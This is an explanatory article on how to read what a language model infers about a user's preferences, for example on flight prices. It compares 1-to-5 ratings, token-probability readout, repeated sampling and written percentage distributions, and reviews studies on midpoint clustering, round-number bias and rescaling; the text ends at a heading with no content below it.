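# Asking a language model what a user prefers: 1-to-5 ratings compared with written probability distributions

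## The two questions and the ways to read their answers

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text piece by piece. Companies increasingly use these models as assistants that recommend flights, products or articles. These assistants have to infer what a user likes, often from a handful of past choices. Two common ways to find out what a model has inferred are to ask it for a rating on a short scale, such as 1 to 5, or for a percentage for each point on that scale.

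Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used both formats in an experiment on flight recommendations. In their example, a user asks for help choosing between three flights and mentions having fixed preferences, without saying what they are. One flight costs $370, leaves at 2 pm and takes two and a half hours with one stop. Another costs $730, leaves at 10 pm and takes nearly four and a half hours without a stop. The third costs $900 and takes sixteen hours. The model recommends the $370 flight, and the user replies that this is wrong and that they prefer the $730 one.

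The rating question comes next: on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price? A 1 means the user strongly prefers a cheaper flight, 2 that they prefer a cheaper one, 3 that they have no strong preference, 4 that they prefer a more expensive one, and 5 that they strongly prefer a more expensive one. In the example, the model answers 1.

The percentage question repeats all of this word for word and adds a request for the probability of each point, written as an integer between 0 and 100 in a fixed layout. Its example answer is 70, 10, 15, 5 and 0.

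Qiu and colleagues print these answers to illustrate the format, so they aren't evidence of how models usually respond. Still, it is a little odd that both answers favor a strong preference for cheap flights when the user has just turned down the cheapest one. They could be right, since the $730 flight is also non-stop, and a person who likes low fares may dislike stops even more. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that models without special training often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option, so the answers could also reflect that habit. One choice isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The percentages at least give a 20% chance that the user doesn't mind the price or likes to pay more, a possibility that the single rating of 1 doesn't show.

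### What the model computes before it answers

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are chunks such as a word, part of a word, or a digit. At each step, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next; these probabilities are called the next-token distribution. Software then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At temperature 0, which Qiu and colleagues used throughout, it always takes the most probable token. At temperature 1, it draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities.

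Developers first pre-train these models to predict upcoming words in a large collection of text, then post-train them to follow instructions and act as assistants. Post-training changes the next-token probabilities, so an assistant's probabilities no longer simply estimate how a text found on the internet would continue.

Just before the model answers the rating question, it has a probability for each of "1", "2", "3", "4" and "5". The software picks one digit, and the user sees only that digit. The answer to the percentage question is longer, and the software picks every token in it the same way. If the software picks "70", then "60" or "80" may have been almost as probable. So the 70% that the model writes about the user's taste is a different quantity from the probability with which it wrote "70".

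### Four readings

It follows that the format of the question and the way of reading the answer are separate choices, though people often run them together. Someone who asks for a rating can take the digit as written. They can also ask the same question many times, at a temperature above 0, and count how often each digit comes back (repeated sampling). Or they can ignore the written digit and look up the next-token probabilities of the five digits directly (token readout). The model usually gives some probability to tokens other than the five digits, so one rescales:

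$$p_k = \frac{P(k)}{P(1)+P(2)+P(3)+P(4)+P(5)}$$

Here $P(k)$ is the model's probability for digit $k$ as the next token. In an invented example, the digits 1 to 5 have probabilities 0.42, 0.18, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.20. Dividing each digit's probability by their sum, 0.80, gives 52.5%, 22.5%, 15%, 7.5% and 2.5%.

There is normally one way to read an answer to the percentage question, which is to take the numbers as written and divide them by their total if they don't add up to 100. Qiu and colleagues found that the numbers typically did add up to 100.

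| Reading | Question | What one gets | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written digit | Rating | One point of the scale | Text output |
| Repeated sampling | Rating, asked many times | A count for each point | Text output, many calls, some randomness in the pick |
| Token readout | Rating | A probability for each point | Token probabilities |
| Written distribution | Percentages | A percentage for each point | Text output |

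Papers use different names for these methods. Qiu and colleagues call token readout "scoring" and the written distribution "generation". Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents call the written distribution a "verbalized distribution". *QSTN* (2025), which describes a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models, groups written distributions with single written answers because both are ordinary text produced under formatting instructions. It puts methods that use token probabilities in a separate category.

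Repeated sampling and token readout are more alike than they appear in the table. If the model answers with a bare digit and the temperature is 1, each digit's share of the samples approaches its token probability as the number of samples grows. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) relies on this when it takes its 1-to-5 answers from the token probabilities of the five digits where they are available and from ten samples at temperature 1 otherwise. Ten samples give a coarse estimate, because each share must be a multiple of 10% and a rating with a true probability of 5% will be missing from about 60% of such runs.

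The two readings differ when the model reasons in writing before it answers, because each sample follows its own line of reasoning, while a token readout taken at the end reflects only one.

Token readout also has two practical problems. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of getting closed answers from models that simulated respondents to political surveys. They point out that a model may begin with words such as "My answer is", so that its first token isn't an answer. Researchers can supply those words in advance or restrict the model to tokens that are valid answers. The other problem is that many providers return probabilities for only the most likely tokens (OpenAI's interface returned the top 20), so an unlikely answer may have no reported probability. Neither problem is specific to politics, and both can also affect a question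 about flight prices.

The way a model's answer is read can make a large difference. Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, asked models whether a given customer would act, for example by redeeming a coupon, and checked the answers against what the customer had done. They kept the model and the facts about the customer fixed and compared a token readout of "yes" against "no" taken immediately, the same readout taken after the model had written a short rationale, and a written number from 0 to 100. The immediate readout ranked customers better than the readout after the rationale in 12 of 13 comparisons, by up to 14.5 points on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Most of these models had extra training on shopping data, and the gaps were largest among those, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry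 over to an ordinary assistant guessing a user's tastes.

### What closed models allow

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and apply all four readings. A closed model sits behind its company's interface, and the company decides what comes out. Qiu and colleagues used token readout for the open-weight models Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. For Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini they had to fall back on the percentage question. This has an awkward consequence: where their results compare the stated beliefs of an open model with those of a closed one, they also compare two readings. (A side test on Gemma 2 found token readout the more accurate.)

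Token probabilities have not become easier to access with newer models. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, requests must leave out token probabilities and temperature unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that setting, though the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna have it. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents an interface for software written for OpenAI's models, lists requests for token probabilities as ignored. That interface accepts a temperature between 0 and 1 but returns only one answer per request, so drawing several samples requires several calls.

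Some researchers therefore choose the method based on the type of model. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), where models judged whether an animal fit a series of questions and answers, the experimenters took probabilities from tokens for models that answer directly and from written numbers for reasoning models. When a written answer didn't follow the required layout, which happened less than once in a thousand times, they entered 50% for yes and 50% for no.

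The number of options also affects which methods are feasible. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) wanted models to spread a traveller's preferences over 300 airports. They judged token readout and repeated sampling of single choices infeasible for that many options, so they asked for written distributions, up to twenty per prompt, and averaged them. This difficulty doesn't arise with a five-point scale.

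### Where the two formats come from

Both formats are older than language models. The psychologist Rensis Likert introduced five-point scales for measuring attitudes in 1932, and questionnaires still use them. In 1946, S. S. Stevens gave the name "ordinal" to scales whose points have an order but aren't necessarily evenly spaced. The price question uses an ordinal scale. A 1 means a stronger preference for cheap flights than a 2, but the difference between 1 and 2 may not equal the difference between 2 and 3. Probability questions entered consumer surveys in the 1960s, when the economist F. Thomas Juster found that a household's stated chance of buying a car predicted purchases better than a yes-or-no answer about whether it intended to buy one.

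In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) made early use of a probability question to elicit a model's guess about a particular person. Participants spent up to five minutes conveying their preferences, such as which online articles they like to read, by answering questions, labelling examples or writing a description. GPT-4 then received this record and a new article, and had to write the probability, between 0 and 1, that the person would want to read it. If it wrote 0.8 and the person said no, it scored 0.2.

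This choice was partly practical. When Li and colleagues asked for a plain yes or no, the model sometimes gave the same answer for the entire test set. They also couldn't use token probabilities, because OpenAI's interface didn't provide them for GPT-4. In addition, they wanted to give credit for uncertainty, since nobody can always guess what a person likes. They name two forerunners, Gwern Branwen's 2020 experiments with GPT-3 and 2022 work by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans on teaching models to express uncertainty in words.

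### Whose preference, and what counts as a good answer

Researchers often call what such answers imply about a particular user's wants the model's "belief" about the user. The term does not imply that the model is convinced of anything, and this belief is separate from what the model itself favours. The two are easy to confuse because the same method can measure both. The paper on human rights principles reads the same five digits from the same kind of next-token distribution, but its questions concern the model's own stance on limiting those rights. Ahnert and colleagues draw a similar line in survey research between simulating people and evaluating the model.

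A 1 on the price question might reflect this user's choices, a general assumption about travellers, or the model's own tendency to favour thrift, and the rating alone doesn't show which. One way to find out is to change only the user's choices. If the answer stays the same however strong the new evidence is, we learn little about the user from it.

Two further terms, consistency and calibration, describe the quality of the answers. Answers are consistent if they agree when they should, for example when a question is repeated or reworded, or when a stated preference is compared with the flight the model recommends. Huang and colleagues use "consistency" more narrowly, for how closely the model's distributions match when they ask the same question again. Calibration is how closely the model's probabilities match how often its statements turn out to be true. If a calibrated model puts 70% on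 "strongly prefers a cheaper flight" for each of a hundred users, about seventy of them should have that preference. One answer about one user can't show whether a model is calibrated.

A model can be consistent or calibrated without being very useful. If it wrote 70, 10, 15, 5 and 0 for every user, it would be perfectly consistent across repeats. It would also be calibrated if the users happened to divide in those proportions, even though its answers would contain nothing specific to any individual user.

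## What a 1-to-5 rating keeps and what it loses

### From the rating question to a number

Just before a model answers the rating question, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax turns logits into probabilities. Restricted to the five digits, it reads

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of digit $k$ and $T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ this is the same rescaling as before. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), in which models play different personas and answer with a rating from 0 to 5, uses the same formula with six digits. Companies' interfaces usually return the logarithms of probabilities instead of logits, but this makes no difference, because the two differ by the same constant for every token and the constant cancels.

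Restricting the calculation to the digits 1 to 5 excludes tokens that aren't ratings, such as the punctuation, blank space and unrelated words mentioned in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026). However, rescaling the digits' probabilities to sum to 100% hides how much probability they had originally. A combined probability of 0.95 and one of 0.05 can produce identical percentages, even though in the second case the model would probably have written something other than a rating.

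Some researchers therefore first check the total probability the model gives to the allowed answers. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), which describes a way to steer recommender systems with ordinary-language requests, takes ratings from the tokens "1" to "5" and requires their probabilities to add up to more than 0.9. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) excludes cases with a total below 0.90 from any analysis that needs the whole distribution.

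A digit can also be missing from the short list of tokens that an interface returns. *Moral Susceptibility* then gives it the smallest probability on the list, which is slightly too high and makes the model look a little less certain than it is. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of models that grade answers about images from 1 to 5, assigns it 0.00001. The study used this value in fewer than 0.5% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no measurable effect on the results.

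If the model writes more than a bare digit, a program has to find the rating in the text. The program in *VLM Judges* first looks for "Score:" followed by a digit, then for a digit near the word "score" or "rating". If both searches fail, it takes the last digit from 1 to 5 anywhere in the answer, which in an answer about flights could be the number of stops. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) enters the lowest score, 1, when it finds no valid rating. That may be reasonable for grading text, but on the price question it would record an answer with no valid rating as a strong preference for cheap flights.

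There are three common ways to reduce the five percentages to one number. The first is to take the most likely digit, which is what the model writes at temperature 0. The second is to draw a digit at random according to the percentages, as happens at temperature 1. The third is to compute the mean, $\mu = \sum_k k\,p_k$. In an example from *Expected Value Alignment*, a model puts 0.4 on a score of 3 and 0.6 on a score of 4. The most likely digit is 4, but the mean is 3.6, which the model could not have given as a whole-number rating.

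### Two users with the same rating

Suppose a model has seen a few choices by each of two users, and its token readouts on the price question are the following invented numbers.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely digit | Mean | Standard deviation | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow readout | 2% | 8% | 80% | 8% | 2% | 3 | 3.00 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Wide readout | 25% | 20% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 3 | 2.65 | 1.28 | 1.54 |

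At temperature 0, the model writes 3 for both users. The wide readout puts 45% on a preference for cheaper flights and only 25% on a preference for more expensive ones, while the narrow readout puts 10% on each side. The wide readout's lean towards cheap flights shows up in its mean but not in the written digit. A single random draw from the wide readout doesn't reliably show the lean either, because it returns 3 in 30% of cases and 1 in 25%.

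The last two columns measure how spread out the probability is. Entropy, measured in nats, is $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. It is 0 when all the probability is on one digit and highest, at $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, when each digit has 20%. The wide readout is close to that maximum.

Entropy ignores the order of the digits, which matters on a 1-to-5 scale. If a model put half its probability on 1 and half on 5, the entropy would be 0.69, slightly less than that of the narrow readout, even though the two ratings represent opposite views of the user. The standard deviation would be 2.0, reflecting how far apart the ratings are.

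The mean changes with the temperature in the formula. At $T=0.5$, the wide readout becomes roughly 28, 18, 40, 10 and 4%, and its mean drops from 2.65 to 2.46, although the most likely digit is still 3. The mean also treats the steps of the scale as equal, which an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee. Suppose the model gives one user a 100% chance of being a 2, and another a 50% chance of being a 1 and a 50% chance of being a 3. Both have a mean of 2, but only because the ratings are numbered at equal intervals. If the step from "strongly prefers cheaper" to "prefers cheaper" is twice as large as the next one, the second user has the stronger average preference for cheap flights.

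The most likely digit and the median don't have this problem, since stretching the scale leaves them at the same point. *VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) describes a software library for model judges that offers another solution, a weighted sum over the digits whose weights can be learned from data. Learning the weights requires examples with known answers, which an assistant won't have for a new user.

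Qiu and colleagues used such probabilities for their open-weight models. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether these probabilities should be called beliefs.

### What a 3 can mean

On the price question, a 3 means that the user has no strong preference. This can be correct, because some of Qiu and colleagues' simulated users don't care about the price. For each flight feature, a simulated user may strongly or weakly prefer high or low values, or have no preference.

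But 3 is also a sensible guess for a model that has learned nothing about the user. If all five points are equally likely, a guess of 3 is off by 1.2 points on average, whereas a guess of 1 or 5 is off by 2. A model that avoids large errors, or imitates people who do, would therefore choose 3.

A distribution with 100% on 3 and one with 20% on every point have the same mean, 3.0. Taken at face value, the first means that the user is indifferent to price, so an assistant can compare the flights on other grounds. The second means that the model's answer is uncertain. Price may still matter a great deal to the user, so it would help to ask.

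Reading the probabilities a model assigns to each rating token can distinguish an indifferent user from one whose preference is unclear only if the model uses the scale as worded. A model that uses 3 for "can't tell" could put nearly all its probability on 3, which would look like certainty that the user is indifferent. More detailed probabilities don't solve this, because the scale has no separate option for "can't tell".

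People use middle points in the same way. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) cites an earlier survey study that found that most people who picked "neither agree nor disagree" had no view. The option was partly a face-saving way to say "don't know".

An obvious remedy is to offer separate answers for indifference and uncertainty. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on 24 models, though it asked about the models' own values, not a user's preferences. In one part, each model compared pairs of values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy. In the other, it chose between two actions in concrete dilemmas, 3,000 in all. Each part produced a ranking of 16 values. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, measured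 how well the two rankings agreed.

Some prompts required the models to pick a side, while others also allowed them to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When the abstract comparisons allowed these neutral answers, models gave them between 48.2% and 100% of the time. When the experimenters left neutral answers out of the rankings, the rankings' agreement with forced choices in the dilemmas rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Apparently, many of the forced answers to the abstract comparisons had been nearly random and had added noise to the ranking.

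The experimenters then allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, and the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Some models now gave a neutral answer to almost every dilemma, which left few decisive answers to build a ranking from, so the drop doesn't show that the models' values had become less consistent.

The models also differed in which neutral answer they used. Gemma 3 4B chose "Equal Preference" in about 70% of cases, while Qwen 3 8B mostly chose "Depends". A scale with a single middle point would have merged these two answers. If the result carries over to questions about users, a "can't tell" option should make the remaining ratings more informative, but some models might give hardly any ratings.

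### Clustering on the middle

The most detailed evidence that direct ratings cluster at 3 comes from market research. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. Each participant had seen one product and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy it. The experimenters then had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answer the same question in the role of the participants, given a picture of the product and the person's details, such as age and income where these were known. This is survey simulation, so it tests whether a simulated group resembles a real one, not whether the model can predict what a particular person wants.

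When the models had to reply with a single digit, they usually replied 3, occasionally 2 or 4, and almost never 1 or 5. Most of the real participants had answered 4 or 5, and the average answer was 4.0.

Maier and colleagues compared real and simulated answers by adding up each group's shares from 1 upwards and finding the largest gap between the two running totals. Similarity is 1 minus that gap. Suppose 5, 5, 15, 35 and 40% of real participants choose the points from 1 to 5, and the model always answers 3. By point 3, the running totals are 25% and 100%, so the largest gap is 0.75 and the similarity is 0.25. In the study, the average similarity was 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for Gemini.

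The same ratings did fairly well on another measure. The experimenters correlated the products' average simulated ratings with their average human ratings. They divided the result by the correlation between two random halves of the human participants, because the human averages are themselves noisy. This ratio, which they call correlation attainment, was about 80% for both models. The models had given their occasional 2s and 4s to the right products often enough to rank them in roughly the right order.

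A rating can therefore be useful for ranking even when it is badly wrong as a description. If an assistant only needs to know which of two users cares more about price, ratings compressed towards the middle of the scale may be enough. But someone who reads each 3 as "no strong preference" will often be wrong.

Changing the prompt did little to correct the narrow range of ratings. When the experimenters nudged the models towards the upper end of the scale, the distributions became a little more realistic, but the ranking of products got worse. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 increased GPT-4o's similarity only from 0.26 to 0.29. The extremes may have been missing partly because the software drew only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. With this cutoff, a model with the narrow readout above would never answer 1 or 5. The experimenters didn't read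 the token probabilities, so their results don't show how much spread the digits concealed.

Studies of model judges, which are models that grade text, report a similar pattern. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several in which the judges compressed their scores towards the centre and avoided the extremes.

Models sometimes predict the middle answer too rarely and sometimes too often. Huang and Lee had three newer models, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, predict the answers of 340 Americans to two survey questions about vaccines. On a five-point question about whether vaccines are safe, 26% of the people chose "neither agree nor disagree", but the models predicted that answer for 0%, 5% and 1% of them. On a three-point question about confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety, the same models predicted the middle answer for between 56% and 86%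 of people, but only 38% chose it.

The midpoint of the first scale can mean having no opinion, while the midpoint of the second means moderate confidence. Huang and Lee tentatively suggest that the models infer a position from each person's profile and fail to represent people who have no position. They also cite a comparison in which human respondents chose "not sure" 16% of the time and simulated respondents chose it 4% of the time. If this explanation is right, the wording of the midpoint affects how often a model chooses it. "No strong preference" on the price question is closer to the neutral option than to the moderate one, so a newer model might give too few 3s. This is a guess, because neither study asked a model about a user whose choices it had seen.

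### Rating a sentence instead of asking for a digit

Maier and colleagues propose semantic similarity rating, a method that doesn't ask the model for a digit. The model first writes a free-text answer about how likely it is to buy the product. A reply such as "I'd probably buy it" could be a 4 or a 5, and converting it to a single rating would discard that ambiguity.

A second model, an embedding model, turns the reply into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same for five reference statements, one for each point of the scale, which range from an unlikely purchase to a likely one. The cosine similarity between two lists, the cosine of the angle between them when treated as arrows, measures how close the reply is to each statement. The probability of point $r$ is then proportional to

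$$\gamma_r - \min_s \gamma_s$$

where $\gamma_r$ is the similarity between the reply and reference statement $r$.

For example, suppose the similarities are 0.52, 0.55, 0.60, 0.68 and 0.64. Subtracting the smallest leaves 0, 0.03, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.12, and dividing by their sum gives about 0, 8, 21, 41 and 31%. Without the subtraction, the result would be almost flat, from 17% to 23%, because even opposite statements about buying something have quite similar text. But the subtraction always gives the least similar rating 0%. Maier and colleagues reduce this effect by averaging over six sets of reference statements.

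With this method, similarity to the human distributions rose to 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.80 for Gemini, and correlation attainment rose to about 90% for both. A simpler variant, in which the same model read its own reply and converted it to a digit, gave similarities of 0.72 and 0.59, with attainment of 85% and 92%. Writing a sentence first was evidently enough to improve the ranking of the products, and comparing it with reference statements mainly improved the shape of the distribution.

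A distribution can have a more realistic shape but carry less information. In one test, the experimenters left out all personal details, and Gemini's similarity to the real distributions rose to 0.91. But with the best set of reference statements, attainment fell from 92% to 50%. The simulated consumers liked nearly everything, as the real ones did, and their answers were much less useful for predicting which products people preferred.

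It is also unclear how well the method works beyond these surveys. Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference statements by hand for the same 57 surveys they report results on. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) tried the method on 69 test answers from several domains. The share of exact matches with the expected rating ranged from 33% to 90%, and results were weak for questions about ease and importance. One researcher assigned the expected ratings, so some mismatches may be matters of opinion.

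One could apply the method to flights by asking the model for a sentence describing how the user feels about price, then comparing that sentence with five statements about price. The resulting percentages would measure how close the sentence is to each statement, so they would reflect how ambiguous the sentence is. A model that knows little about the user but writes "this person loves a bargain" would still produce a distribution that leans heavily towards 1.

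### The mean, ties and written reasoning

Wang and colleagues compared the mean with the most likely digit in experiments on model judges. In one set-up, a judge scored each of two texts from 1 to 9, and the experimenters checked whether people preferred the text with the higher score. Across four judges and several ways of asking, the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

The difference came largely from ties. Using the most likely digit, GPT-4o gave both texts the same score in 17% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 35%. Comparing the means still identified the right text in 72% of GPT-4o's ties and 69% of Llama's, compared with 50% for guessing. When the digits differed, the mean and the most likely digit were about equally accurate. The two users described above, who both have a rating of 3, are an example of such a tie. A five-point scale would probably produce more ties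 than a nine-point one.

A finer scale didn't remove ties when the score was the most likely number. With scores from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's share of ties was 20%, slightly higher than before, which could happen if a model favours a few round numbers. When the score was the mean rounded to the nearest whole number, ties fell from 16% to 3%.

Wang and colleagues also had the judges write a short explanation before the score. This reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the nine-point scale, and that of Llama's from 0.8 to 0.5. After writing an explanation, a model gives the score that fits it and puts much less probability on other scores.

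The loss reduced Llama's accuracy. On one of the two test sets, its accuracy using the mean was 72.7% with an explanation and 79.3% without. The difference was smaller using the most likely digit (69.6% and 72.2%), as one would expect if the explanation mainly destroys information that the digit never carried. GPT-4o's accuracy changed by about one point or less in either direction. These were short explanations by models from 2024, and the judges weren't guessing a person's tastes. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the topic. A narrow distribution over ratings after written reasoning may only show that the rating is consistent with what the model has just written.

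### How much the scale matters

Whoever writes the question also chooses the numbers on the scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity. They tested four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) and three levels of detail in the instructions. They converted all scores to the 1-to-7 range and compared the models' scores with average human ratings.

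Most of the differences were small. Changing only the scale moved a model's average score by 0.06 points for sentiment and 0.19 for toxicity, but in the worst case it moved by 0.93. The −3 to 3 scale caused most of this variation. On that scale, the models rated sentences an average of 0.31 points more toxic than people did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the models treated 0 as neutral, although −3 meant harmless and 0 meant moderately toxic. Longer instructions that defined the points on the scale reduced the error. For sentiment, where 0 does mean neutral, the −3 to 3 scale had no more bias than the 1-to-7 scale.

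This suggests a rule for questions about users, though the study didn't test any such questions. A scale from −2 to 2 would suit a preference for cheap or expensive flights, because that preference runs in two directions from a neutral centre. The importance of price to a user runs only from none to a lot, so a zero in the middle of the scale would risk the same mistake.

The finer scales did slightly better, with an average error of 0.44 points per sentence compared with 0.55 for the two coarser ones. Part of that gap is due to the scales rather than the models, because the human standard was an average over ten or fifteen people and could be a value like 4.4, which a whole-number answer from 1 to 7 can't match.

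Finer scales also make token readout harder. Some models write "23" as two tokens, "2" and "3", so finding its probability requires multiplying the probability of "2" by the probability of "3" given "2", as *Prompt framing* does. One also has to distinguish a "2" that stands alone from the start of "20". A five-point scale avoids these problems because every answer is a single digit.

For sentiment, the choice of model mattered at least as much as the scale. Across the twelve combinations of scale and instructions, five different models ranked first at least once for sentiment, and six did for toxicity. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on the 0-to-100 scale. A model that rates well on one scale may therefore do worse on another, even with the same sentences and human standard.

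## How a model writes a probability distribution

A model that answers the percentage question about flight prices with 70, 10, 15, 5 and 0 doesn't produce the five numbers at once. It writes 70, then writes 10 after a text that already contains the 70, and continues like this to the end. If $w_k$ is the percentage it writes for point $k$, the probability of the whole answer is

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_5)=P(w_1)\,P(w_2\mid w_1)\,P(w_3\mid w_1,w_2)\cdots P(w_5\mid w_1,\dots,w_4)$$

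When a model writes out a distribution, it has to make the percentages add up to 100 itself, unlike with a token readout. If it writes 70% for the first option, only 30% remains for the other four. If it then writes 10%, 15% and 5%, the last number has to be 0%. That 0% may be only the remainder, rather than a judgment that the user couldn't strongly prefer expensive flights. If the question listed the points from 5 down to 1, the remainder would go to a strong preference for cheap flights instead.

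The answer is also only one of many that the model could have written, and a reader can't tell from it how probable it or the others were. Even at temperature 0, it isn't necessarily the most probable answer, because the software takes the most probable token at each step without looking ahead. Suppose the first number is 70 with probability 0.40 and 60 with probability 0.35. The model has five equally likely ways to continue after 70, but after 60 it has a 90% chance of continuing with 20, 10, 5 and 5. The software writes 70, and the full answer has a probability of 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08, although the answer 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 had a probability of 0.35 × 0.90, or about 0.32.

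### Sums and rescaling

In Qiu and colleagues' study, the models' numbers typically summed to 100, probably in part because five whole numbers are easy to add. Huang and colleagues set a harder task with their 300 airports. Their prompt asks the model to act as a traveller of a certain age and education, and names a departure airport. The model then has to write destinations with probabilities between 0 and 1 that sum to 1.

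Nine open-weight models each gave 20 answers for departures from Indianapolis. The median total probability was 0.98, but only 40% of the totals were between 0.95 and 1.05, and nearly half missed 1 by more than a tenth. The models also erred in different directions, with a median total of 0.81 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.29 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3 235B's totals were consistently close to 1.

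The two studies differ in more than the number of options. Huang and colleagues asked for decimals and didn't fix how many airports the models should list. The decimals therefore had to add up to 1 across a list whose length wasn't known in advance. Llama 3.3 70B named between 15 and 19 airports in its first answer for each of four departure airports.

Llama 3.1 8B often put its probabilities in a formatted holiday plan or in ordinary sentences, or hit the length limit before finishing. The first version of the experimenters' program could read only 3 of the model's 20 answers for different kinds of traveller. After the experimenters raised the length limit and made the program accept more formats, it could read all 20, and the number of different destinations rose from 27 to 131.

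Rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1, but it can distort individual probabilities. Suppose two models both write 0.15 for Chicago, and their totals are 0.81 and 1.29. After rescaling, Chicago has 18.5% in the first distribution and 11.6% in the second. This is right if each model's numbers are all off by the same factor. But in the first distribution, the missing 19% may belong to airports the model didn't name, in which case Chicago should stay at 15%.

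The same problem can arise with five options. If a model writes 70, 10, 15, 5 and 20, which add up to 120, rescaling gives roughly 58, 8, 13, 4 and 17. If the final 20 was a slip, rescaling has lowered the 70 for no reason. The rescaled numbers don't show that the original total was wrong, so it makes sense to record that total alongside them.

### Round numbers and zeros

Models also tend to reuse the same few numbers. The most detailed evidence comes from tests in which a model answers a factual or mathematical question and then states its confidence in the answer. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three sets of such questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its confidence scores. Between 89% and 97% of the numbers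 were multiples of five.

Some of these numbers look like defaults. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68% of cases, but only 79% of those answers were correct. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were correct.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale to run from 3 to 38. The models still chose multiples of five 58% to 68% of the time, although these make up only 7 of the 36 whole numbers in that range. If the models worked out a precise confidence and rounded it to suit the scale, they should have stopped favoring multiples of five. Up to 21% of their answers also fell clearly outside the range. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence at all, the answers still clustered near the top.

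A scale from 0 to 20 worked best for stating confidence. Dai and Wang measured how well the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using a ratio that is 1 when the confidence loses none of the available information. The ratio was 0.03 to 0.08 higher on the 0-to-20 scale than on the 0-to-100 scale for all six models and for a seventh added as a check. The coarsest scale, 0 to 5, did worst for every model.

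The 0-to-20 scale seems to have worked better than the 0-to-100 scale because it has fewer of the round numbers that models tend to choose. It didn't offer more values than the models were already using, since there are 21 whole numbers from 0 to 20 and also 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100. In the two models whose token probabilities Dai and Wang examined, multiples of five held 92% and 94% of the probability on the 0-to-100 scale, but only 67% and 70% on the 0-to-20 scale. They attribute this tendency to how often round numbers occur in training text, which fits the result, though they didn't examine any training text.

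One could apply the idea to a preference question by asking the model to divide 20 counters among the five ratings. Nobody in these studies tried this, and a distribution differs from a single confidence figure because its five probabilities must add up to 1.

Rounding to the nearest 5% loses little information from a distribution over five options, unless it turns a small probability into 0. It moves each percentage by at most 2.5 points, and there are 10,626 ways to divide 100% among five options in multiples of 5%. But if a 2% chance that a user likes expensive flights is rounded to 0%, the distribution rules out a preference that was only unlikely.

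A 0 matters when a program multiplies the numbers. Qiu and colleagues multiply a model's answers about price, duration, stops and departure time to get a probability for each possible set of preferences. Their 624 simulated users each have a different set. The 0 in the example answer gives a probability of zero to all 125 users who strongly prefer expensive flights, regardless of the model's other answers. In their experiment, the model gives new answers after each round, so it can replace the 0. In a system that stores the distribution and multiplies it by new evidence, a 0 would always stay 0. Adding a small amount to every point before rescaling avoids this, but the program then uses numbers that the model didn't write.

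### Spread that repeated choices don't show

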